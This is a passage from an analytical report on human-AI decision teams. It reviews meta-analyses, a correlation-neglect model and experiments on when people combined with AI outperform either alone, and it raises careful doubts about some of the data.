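The overall loss is fairly robust. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever comparison, experiment or paper the researchers left out, and they found no sign that journals had favoured either gains or losses against the better member. They did find signs of publication bias in the comparison with humans alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. (Using whichever member scored higher as the bar also makes the bar slightly too high, because the winner of a close contest has usually had some luck. With 50 people in the human-only group and two equally good members, this would cost the team only about 0.06.)

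The results also seemed to improve over time. The average was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, notes that the later experiments showed no overall effect in either direction. But the improvement has not carried over to generative AI. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which draws on an almost entirely different set of papers, found a loss of 0.35. When they removed 8 outlying experiments out of 54, the loss shrank to 0.20, about the same as in the first review.

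### Where "only 30% succeed" comes from

Researchers often cite a second figure, that only 30% of studies find complementarity. For example, Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a review of 53 studies, of which only 16 demonstrated it. That review appears in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2021). Schemmer's doctoral thesis, *From Competition to Complementarity* (2023), reprints the review and gives the full count.

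The review covered only 29 articles, but the reviewers made a separate entry for each experimental condition, so an article that tested two kinds of explanation appeared at least twice. Of the 93 resulting entries, 53 had all the numbers needed to check for complementarity. Sixteen of the 53 showed complementarity, and all 16 came from two articles. Eleven were in an article on tasks involving text, and five were in an article on guessing people's ages from photographs.

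So the evidence of success was narrower than "30% of studies" suggests. It is also old, since the reviewers stopped searching in March 2021. They covered only experiments on explainable AI, meaning systems that give some account of how they reached an answer. A similar count from the 2024 review is less discouraging. The team beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy. Neither percentage is a success rate for human-AI teams in general, because researchers choose which tasks to study and often test several variants of the same one.

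### Whether feedback changes the verdict

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. They argue that the experiments gave people almost no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the reanalysis in a press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (15 October 2026), and described the earlier verdict as "overly pessimistic".

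Six of the researchers recorded design features for all 370 comparisons, and two of them coded each one independently. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice beforehand and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Berger and colleagues then estimated how teams performed compared with their better member, with and without feedback. They averaged over many statistical models, some of which allowed for publication bias.

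| | Comparisons | Team against better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The last two rows show the clearest contrast. When the AI explained its answers, teams with feedback did about 0.60 better than teams without it, and Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that this difference is positive. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Across all the experiments, the difference was 0.34, with a probability of 84%. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can check them against the truth. Someone who never learns the right answer may find a fluent explanation of a wrong answer as convincing as an explanation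 of a right one.

The pattern is interesting, but there isn't much data behind it. The best result rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the original review's other variables to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect held. But a single paper, on classifying beer and Amazon reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test, supplied more than a third of the comparisons with feedback. There is also a small discrepancy between the table above, which has 172 comparisons with explanations, and the 2024 review, which listed 142.

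Even if the pattern is real, much of the original finding still holds. Teams without feedback, nearly three-quarters of the comparisons, still did worse on average than their better member. The original losses also came from experiments in which the AI was stronger, but the main estimates combine these with experiments in which the human was stronger.

Using case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This learning can bring a team up to the AI's level. To exceed that level, the person has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong, which requires seeing it make mistakes. Over 30 cases, an AI that is right 80% of the time makes about six mistakes, while one that is right 98% of the time will probably make none.

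Feedback is also delayed or unavailable in many of the settings where people most want a second judge. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a company that rejects a job applicant never sees how well she would have done. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

### What is left to gain as the AI improves

The argument for leaving the decision to the AI gets stronger as the AI gets more accurate. No team can be right more than 100% of the time, so a team can't gain more than the better member's error rate. If the AI is right 98% of the time, adding a human can gain at most two percentage points. This limit holds even for teams whose members talk and solve cases that both had got wrong. A team that has to choose between its members' answers can gain at most the opportunity, which is the share of cases that the better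 member gets wrong and the other gets right.

The table shows what happens if the AI improves while the human stays at 70% and their errors remain independent.

| AI's accuracy | Most any team could gain | Opportunity (only the human right) | Risk (only the AI right) | Risk ÷ opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 points | 7% | 27% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 5 points | 3.5% | 28.5% | 8.1 |
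| 98% | 2 points | 1.4% | 29.4% | 21 |

The last column is the break-even ratio from the first section. At 80% accuracy, a moderately good signal is enough. At 98%, overrides have to be 21 times as likely where they help as where they hurt. If the human overrules the AI on 60% of the cases where only she is right, she must overrule it on fewer than 3% of the cases where only it is right. Very few people can tell that reliably when they are wrong. Correlated errors would raise the ratio further.

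The human reviewer also has to be paid. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she would have to read a hundred cases to correct one or two errors, even if she always knew when to overrule it. This is part of why some people expect automation to replace human reviewers eventually.

But the two accuracies alone don't show whether the weaker member can add anything. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of difficult cases correctly and doctors working alone diagnose 45%. Even with a gap that wide, the opportunity could be as high as 20%, if the doctors get every case the AI fails on right, or as low as zero, if they fail on all of those cases too. Researchers have to compare the answers case by case to measure the opportunity, and they have to test a team to find out whether doctors can use it.

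Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, did test one, on a task where people outperformed AI: assessing whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, which reproduced 37% of results. But they did no better than people working without AI, and caught fewer of the major errors. In the 2024 review, humans who were stronger than the AI gained from its help on average. Here they didn't, so even that half of the pattern isn't dependable.

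### Mixed designs, costly errors and unfamiliar cases

Critics first reply that an average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one of them. The 2024 review supports this. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% are gains. Teams lost 0.53 on tasks with two possible answers but gained 0.11 on tasks with several categories, though that gain could easily be chance.

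Nearly all the experiments also gave the human the last word. Only three divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI was using to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without their corrections and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI learned both to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than the person and passed the rest to the person. This team scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people who edited summaries written by an AI produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

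Three experiments can't establish much, and the interval around their average gain of 0.22 runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update also found that teams with a division of labour did better relative to their better member, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the AI was the stronger member in both of the successful experiments, and the team beat it by 6 and 9 points. The large loss in the main table therefore comes from letting a weaker human overrule a stronger AI at will, and doesn't show that the human had nothing to contribute. Someone who believes in leaving decisions to the better member could easily accept both results, since neither team gave the human a free veto.

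The critics' second reply is that some errors do more harm than others. Two points of accuracy may matter a great deal in radiology or bail decisions, where Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person may be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it can miss this benefit entirely.

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans, misses 100 tumours and raises 100 false alarms, which makes it 98% accurate. A radiologist then reads the same scans and can add alarms but not cancel them. She catches 60 of the missed tumours and wrongly flags another 600 healthy patients. The team's accuracy is only 92.6%. But if a missed tumour does as much harm as 20 unnecessary follow-up examinations, the team does less harm than the AI alone, equivalent to 1,500 examinations rather than 2,100.

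If missed tumours are so much worse than false alarms, the hospital could set the AI to raise an alarm on weaker evidence, and it might catch the same 60 tumours without a radiologist. A fair comparison would use an AI already set this way. Adding the radiologist then helps only if she finds tumours that the AI couldn't find without raising even more false alarms than she does.

The third reply is that an AI's accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of its accuracy on cases unlike those in the test. Meehl's broken leg is such a case. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of test cases, but one in ten of the cases it is used on is of a kind the test didn't include, and it gets only 70% of those right. Its accuracy in use is then 95.2%, so the most a team could gain is 4.8 points, rather than the two points implied by the test. A person who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of case is worse than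 the AI overall but better on the unfamiliar tenth. Letting her decide those cases would raise the team's accuracy to 96.7%.

In that example, the rule that the better member should decide leads to a team if we apply it separately to each kind of case. But a person or program has to recognise the unfamiliar cases. If people do this by stepping in whenever a case feels unusual, they will again see too many broken-leg exceptions.

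There is little direct evidence on whether people help with unfamiliar cases, and researchers describe the main experiment differently. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested teams on three tasks, including cases unlike those the AI had trained on. Schemmer cites this as early evidence that people improve results on such cases. According to *Confirmation bias*, the teams did no better on them than the AI alone. Both descriptions could be accurate if the teams trailed the AI by less on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

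## The case that people's use of advice is the obstacle

In the 2024 review, when the AI was better than the person, the person with the AI's advice did worse on average than the AI alone. People may still have known things that the AI didn't, but combined that knowledge badly with its advice. Amin and colleagues develop this explanation in a mathematical model. If they are right, letting the AI decide alone loses information that people could contribute with better training, a better interface or a differently trained AI.

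### What the AI's information adds

The model starts with the value of a signal. A signal is anything that bears on the question, such as a doctor's impression or an AI's estimate. Someone who knows nothing about the case can still choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. The value of a signal is how much lower her expected loss would be if she saw the signal and used it as well as possible. This value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the signal.

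For a person who already knows something, the important quantity is the marginal value. With H for the human's information and A for the AI's,

marginal value of A given H = value of A and H together − value of H alone.

This can be larger or smaller than the value of the AI's information by itself. In the rare-disease example from the first section, a single alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, and alarms from both the doctor and the AI mean 83%. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only above 50%. Neither alarm alone would justify treatment, so neither the AI's information nor the doctor's has any value by itself. But among 100,000 patients, both raise the alarm on 49 of the 100 who are ill and on about 10 who are healthy. Treating these patients does more good than harm, and the AI's marginal value to the doctor is that entire net benefit.

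An AI that summarises an X-ray may help a novice a lot but add almost nothing for an expert who has already read the X-ray. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an AI has become more useful to a particular person, since the AI may have improved at things she already knew.

Amin and colleagues then prove an identity:

benefit of assistance = marginal value − penalty for misuse.

The benefit is the human's expected loss without the AI's advice minus her expected loss with it. The penalty measures how far, on average, her decisions are from the best she could have made with both sets of information. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the advice makes her decisions worse. The identity holds exactly for squared error and for the usual scoring of probabilities, but not for plain accuracy.

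The identity doesn't specify how people misuse advice. Amin and colleagues concentrate on correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent evidence when they draw on the same information. The disease example shows how serious this mistake could be. Suppose the AI has learned to repeat the doctor's reading of one blood test, so that the two always raise the alarm together. Two alarms then indicate the same 6.5% chance of disease as one. A doctor who believes the alarms are independent will put the chance at 83% and start treatment. Among 100,000 patients, she would treat 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, whereas without the AI she would have treated nobody.

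### Shared cues and double counting

To study less extreme cases, Amin and colleagues use the pool of cues from the first section and treat each cue as a noisy but unbiased hint about a number, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital. The cues might then include her age, a blood result and how she looks when she gets out of bed. The human and the AI each average the cues they have.

Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. In this model it rises in proportion to the number of cues behind the estimate. Let τ_H be the human's precision, τ_A the AI's, and τ_0 the precision of the guess that anyone would make before seeing the patient. The information overlap is

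λ = cues that both have / cues that the AI has.

An ideal human would separate what is new in the AI's estimate from what she already knew. The new part has precision

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H),

and her expected squared error would be 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new). For a given overlap, a better AI always increases what she gains.

A human who neglects correlation knows how precise each estimate is but treats their errors as unrelated. She therefore averages the initial guess, her own estimate and the AI's, weighting each by its precision. Let T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. If the errors really were unrelated, her expected squared error would be 1/T. But a misleading shared cue pushes both estimates the same way. The covariance of their errors is λ/τ_H, which adds 2τ_Hτ_A × λ/τ_H, or 2λτ_A, to the sum that she divides by T². Her actual expected squared error is

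1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

She also becomes overconfident, because she believes that her error is only the first term.

The human alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI alone has 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). Comparing these with the formula for the assisted human gives the model's thresholds. The AI's advice improves on the human alone (augmentation) if

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H).

When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, because the cost of double counting outweighs the little that is new. The AI alone beats the assisted human (automation) if

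τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ.

Complementarity requires an AI between these two thresholds. Such an AI can exist only if λ is below ½ + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)).

### One case in numbers

Suppose the initial guess and the human's own information both have a precision of 1. The guess has an expected squared error of 1, and the human's information cuts this to 0.5. Suppose also that the overlap is 0.67, so the human already knows about two-thirds of what the AI knows. These assumptions give the following expected squared errors.

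| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human who neglects correlation, with AI | Ideal human, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |
| 1.49 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.450 | 0.402 |

In the first row, the AI's information has a marginal value of about 0.009 and the penalty for misusing it is about 0.020, so the human ends up about 0.011 worse off for having seen it.

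The human who neglects correlation achieves complementarity only if the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10. The gain is largest when the two are equally good, and even then her error is less than 4% below what either would achieve alone. An ideal human would reduce error by 9%.

The table stops at 1.49 because, with an overlap of 0.67, the AI's precision can't exceed 1/0.67. Beyond that, the shared cues would outnumber the human's cues. At 1.49 the AI has every cue the human has, so even an ideal human adds nothing.

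Changing the overlap changes which arrangement is best.

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Assisted human is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | 1.55 to 2.22 |
| 0.67 | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.49 |
| 0.85 | AI precision below 1 | never | 1 to 1.18 |

At an overlap of 0.45, no AI is too weak to help, and an equally good AI cuts the human's error by 13%. At 0.85, no AI that the model allows would improve on the human working alone, so complementarity is impossible. With an equally good AI, her error is 0.522, which is worse than either alone.

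### Whether people really double-count

These results assume that people ignore overlap completely. Laboratory evidence suggests that some people do. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked volunteers, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. Participants read detailed instructions explaining this and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can calculate the other three from the averages.

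In one task the container held 10 items and the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's estimate of 12 enters all four numbers. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. Neglecting this overlap cost participants in the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

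Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's neglect on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the repetition and 1 means taking every message at face value. The median was 0.68 among people who saw the averages and 0.05 among those who saw the original estimates. Most people scored near 0 or 1, so few showed partial neglect individually. Tripling the reward made people spend longer on the tasks, but the median hardly changed, at 0.65 (reported in their appendix).

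The setting affected the bias more than the reward did. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages, though one of those messages was itself the right answer. It came back when people received four messages based on the same two estimates, even though the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, people alternated between original estimates and averages, which drew their attention to the difference. Their average neglect was 0.29, compared with 0.54 in the standard version. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people have more trouble noticing the repetition than correcting for it.

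It is unclear how far this applies to AI advice. Unlike these students, a doctor isn't told which cues the AI used, which puts her at a disadvantage. But she may have only two opinions to combine, and the bias vanished when there were two messages. The students also knew that all four computers were equally good, whereas a doctor may doubt the AI. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes worsened radiologists' diagnoses, but kinds of misuse other than this bias could produce the same result.

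### Whether automation is inevitable

Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves, meaning that the AI alone will eventually beat the assisted human. They add that this assumes people don't get better at using AI. In the first table, the ideal human's error is never higher than the AI's, so someone who learned to discount shared evidence completely would never do worse than the AI alone. Someone who learned to discount it partially would at least take longer to fall behind.

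It is unclear whether people would learn this. In related experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, participants traded in a market and learned the true answer after every round, yet they improved little, if at all. Drawing people's attention to the repetition worked much better. There is even less evidence about AI advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the revised version of their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues found only three studies that gave feedback and tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

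The conclusion also fails if the human's and the AI's information do not overlap. Treating the two sources as independent is then correct, and the assisted human's error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A), which is below the AI's 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) however good the AI becomes.

Some overlap is still not enough to make automation inevitable, because the AI may never get hold of enough of what the human knows. The automation condition is easier to interpret in an equivalent form:

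(2λτ_A − τ_H)(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H².

Here λτ_A is the precision of the shared cues. The left-hand side can be positive only if the shared cues make up more than half of the human's evidence. Suppose a doctor gets 40% of her evidence from talking to patients and examining them, and the AI never sees any of it. With an overlap of 0.45 and the same precisions as before, the AI's precision can rise to 0.6/0.45, about 1.33, before it runs out of cues. The automation threshold is 1.55, so the AI never reaches it, even if the doctor never learns anything about overlap. When Amin and colleagues explain where overlap comes from, they include cues the AI cannot observe, but their result on automation lets the AI improve past any such limit.

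This is only a little comfort to people who want to keep a human involved. In the row of the first table where the AI's precision is 1.3, even an ideal human lowers the AI's error by less than 2%, and an organisation might reasonably decide that this improvement isn't worth a person's salary.

People can also bring about automation by trusting the AI too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, extends the model to yes-or-no questions and allows for people giving the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. A person who gives it less than half the proper weight will eventually do worse than the AI alone, even with no overlap.

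### Whether overlap stays constant as AI improves

The model treats overlap as a property of the field of work that stays roughly the same from one generation of AI to the next. To see why, suppose an AI picks up cues at random from a pool of 1,000, of which the human already has 450. A version that picks up 100 cues will share about 45 of them with the human, and a later version that picks up 800 will share about 360, so the overlap is about 0.45 both times.

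Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap will change if the pool does, for example if the AI gets new kinds of data or people start attending to different cues. Random drawing seems to me the weaker assumption. An AI that learns from text might well first learn facts that thousands of people have written down, which professionals are likely to know too, and learn obscure ones later. Its overlap with a professional would then fall as it improved. For an AI that learned by imitating experts' decisions, overlap might rise instead.

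The difference matters for the prediction about automation. If an AI with a precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.67 then gains only cues that the human lacks, its overlap falls to about 0.52 by the time its precision reaches 1.3. The human who neglects correlation stays ahead of the AI alone until the AI's precision reaches about 1.94, instead of 1.10.

Kong and colleagues made a first measurement using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again with help from a language model. They estimate an overlap of 0.071 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller, weaker model from Meta. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that a more capable model can overlap less with what people know, although the comparison is between two companies' models rather than two generations of the same model. Overlap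 also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

All these values are far below one half, the point above which double counting can make a person judge worse than she would alone. If they are typical, correlation neglect is a minor problem for people who use chatbots to answer questions. It could still be a serious problem for experts who read the same scans or files as the AI.

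### Too little weight on good advice

The ChatBench results show people misusing advice, mainly by giving it too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers in cases where the AI gave a definite answer. The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with an AI. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone. Workers with Llama scored 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7% alone.

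Workers gave the AI's evidence an estimated 0.285 of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. If the AI's evidence pointed to one answer at odds of 9 to 1, a worker would treat it as odds of about 1.9 to 1. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how far they allowed for it.

The estimate may exaggerate people's mistrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered the same question correctly over up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one response and couldn't know that success rate, so giving the response little weight wasn't obviously a mistake.

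Kong and colleagues also simulated what would happen if workers weighed the advice better. Where a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule picked the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. This supports the claim that poor use of advice lowered accuracy. But 87.7% is still slightly below GPT-4o alone, so the simulation provides no evidence that the workers had useful information that GPT-4o lacked. The results are therefore also compatible with the view that the better member should simply decide.

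With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read Llama's reasoning, which the rule couldn't use. So people were using some information well, and a remedy that only told them how often to defer could have removed that advantage.

### What the researchers would change

Amin and colleagues' main proposal is for developers to collect people's judgements along with the true outcomes, then train the AI to predict the part of the outcome that those judgements fail to explain. In the worked case, cutting the overlap from 0.67 to 0.45 while holding the AI's precision at 1 would lower the assisted human's error from 0.482 to 0.433. No AI with an overlap of 0.67 could get her error that low, however precise it was. But people differ, so an AI trained to fill a novice's gaps may give an expert information she already has. The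 developer also needs records of what people thought before they saw any AI output.

For users, they suggest training and interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what repeats the user's own evidence. The experiment with alternating messages partly supports this, because drawing attention to the repetition reduced neglect without lessons in statistics. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a related idea for a radiologist who might take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The screen could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt her to look for other evidence.

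Kong and colleagues also propose using the thresholds to choose, for each task, whether to withhold the AI's advice, show it, or let the AI decide. To do this, an organisation would have to measure the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and do so again whenever the AI changed.

Most surprisingly, they suggest leaving some mistrust in place. In their version of the model, a person who ignores overlap but otherwise gives the AI full weight can be harmed by a weak AI once the overlap exceeds 0.5. If she gives it half weight, a weak AI can harm her only once the overlap exceeds 0.75. But a strong AI then overtakes her sooner, at 1.41 times her own capability instead of 1.62 when the overlap is 0.5. A warning to be sceptical might therefore help an expert who reads the same files as a mediocre AI. The same warning would probably have led the workers with GPT-4o,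 who were already too reluctant to follow its advice, to get fewer answers right.

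## Whether human and AI errors differ, and will go on differing

Using AI advice better helps little if the person and the AI fail on the same cases. People who favour combining the two judgements expect the errors to differ. Those who would leave the decision to the better judge of the two can accept that the errors differ today, but their case gets stronger if the difference shrinks as AI improves.

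### Why errors might differ or coincide

Errors may differ because the person and the AI have different information or handle the same information differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 language models on problems that at least three out of four people had solved. The models did best on maths and algorithms (98%) and worst on problems involving pictures (83%). People showed the opposite order on a larger set of candidate problems, scoring 76% on maths and algorithms and 84% on pictures. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the two sets of problems weren't the same. People made mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images.

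On the other hand, language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on people's ratings. Both readers and models can therefore pick up a misconception that is common in writing. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed too. The same changes led both people and 46 language models to make mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that people and language models made similar kinds of error on reasoning tasks, although the order of the tasks affected the models less. However, people and models can make the same kind of error without failing on the same cases, just as two people who are careless with arithmetic may get different sums wrong.

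Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for forecasting errors that language models inherit from people. Three models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro then measured how much the models and the human forecasters each overestimated the chance of a Yes on each topic. For questions settled before the launch of ChatGPT, the correlation across topics was 0.87. Since those forecasters couldn't have consulted ChatGPT, Spiro concludes that the models learned the bias from human writing. But there were only five topics, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. The models and the people were also scored against the same outcomes, so if few of the technology predictions happened to come true, both would look too optimistic about technology.

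Some cases, such as blurred scans, are also hard for everyone, whatever data the AI learned from.

### When a gain is certain

People often don't know how good an AI is at a given task, because models change every few months and people keep finding new uses for them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, shows when a person can be sure that using such an AI will help.

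In Byun and Wilder's basic model, a person estimates a number and wants to minimize her expected squared error. Let θ be the true value, H her estimate and A the AI's, all shifted to average zero. H is already scaled to be the best forecast she could make alone. She can easily learn how A varies, and how it moves with H, by asking the AI for many estimates and comparing them with her own. Learning how closely A tracks θ is harder, because she needs the true values. So she considers a range of possible relationships between A and θ, and looks for a rule that beats H under all of them. Byun and Wilder show that she only needs to consider rules of the form H + bA, which add a fixed multiple of the AI's estimate to hers.

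Let δ be the lowest covariance between A and θ that she considers possible. It acts as a floor on the AI's quality. Let γ be the highest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, meaning the covariance of H and A once θ is fixed. Some positive b is certain to help if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H).

The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any AI that is sure to track the truth, however weakly, will help. If the errors may be positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person noisier, in direct proportion to γ. The guaranteed fall in squared error is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by Var(A).

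The condition has a simpler equivalent. In this model, γ equals Cov(H, A) − δ × Var(H)/Var(θ), and substituting that into the condition leaves

δ > Cov(H, A).

So even in the worst case she considers, the AI's estimates must move more with the truth than with her own estimates.

For example, suppose θ and A each have a variance of 1, and half the variation in the person's estimates is noise. Then Var(H) is 0.5, and so is her expected squared error when she judges alone.

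| | Cov(H, A) | δ | γ | γ must be below | Error she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, uncorrelated errors | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Weak AI, correlated errors | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 (no gain) |
| Better AI, correlated errors | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 |

The problem is much easier if she knows exactly how A and θ vary together. In the middle row, for example, if the true covariance between A and θ is 0.5, she should add a fifth of the AI's estimate to her own, which cuts her error to 0.46. If it is 0.2, the AI's estimate varies more with hers than with the truth, so she should subtract a tenth of it, which cuts her error to 0.49. If she doesn't know the covariance, she can't tell whether to add or subtract, and the only safe choice is to ignore the AI. If she does know how they vary together, the AI helps whenever its estimate contains any information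 about the truth that hers doesn't.

In Amin and colleagues' model, someone who uses advice perfectly can never be worse off for having it, but she also knows how the AI's information relates to her own. Someone who ignores an AI of unknown quality may be acting reasonably, which complicates the view that people's use of advice is what keeps a human and an AI from judging better together.

Byun and Wilder extend the guarantee for uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors to yes-or-no investment decisions and to errors that don't follow a bell curve. They call the gain complementarity, but in this report's terms it is augmentation, because they compare the team with the human alone and not with the AI alone.

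### How far people's and models' forecasts erred together

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, to see which situation people are in. One dataset was ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, with expert forecasts on 181 of them. The other consisted of 43 social science survey experiments whose effect sizes people had predicted. Human and model errors were positively correlated in both datasets. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts meant to make the models err differently.

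| Prompt | Correlation with human errors, ForecastBench | Correlation with human errors, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Be contrarian | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from the human | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |

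Of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset tested, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation between the model's errors and people's into a negative one. That prompt asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. It raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but made them more useful when combined with people's. People's forecasts, once rescaled, had a squared error of 0.00524. Combining them with the contrarian forecasts cut this by about 6%, compared with about 3% for the ordinary forecasts, whose errors were mildly correlated with people's.

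The ForecastBench figures look unreliable. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514, although answering 50% to every question would give an error of at most 0.25. GPT-5's error was 0.451, but fell to 0.216 when it was prompted to be unreasonable. Experts are unlikely to be that bad, and making forecasts deliberately unreasonable shouldn't halve their error. A mismatch between how forecasts and outcomes were coded would explain both results, and would also push the correlation towards 1.

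Even with sound data, correlations between forecasting errors are hard to interpret, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose Yes and No are equally common. Two forecasters each say about 70% when the answer will be Yes and about 30% when it will be No, with independent scatter of 15 points around those figures. Neither tends to repeat the other's mistakes. But both are about 30 points too low on every Yes and 30 points too high on every No, so their errors correlate at 0.8. Byun and Wilder's theorem concerns the correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed, which here is zero. If they correlated raw errors, as their description suggests, even the 0.216 may be partly an effect of this kind. (φ avoids the problem in this example, because the two forecasters land on the wrong side of 50% independently.)

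The relationship between human and AI forecasts also varied by topic. Byun and Wilder fitted a combining rule to all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. On some topics the rule did as well as one fitted to the topic itself. On experiments about the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, its squared error was 0.0072 higher, which is more than the average squared error of people's rescaled forecasts. A correlation measured in one field may therefore not hold in another.

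### Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal errors

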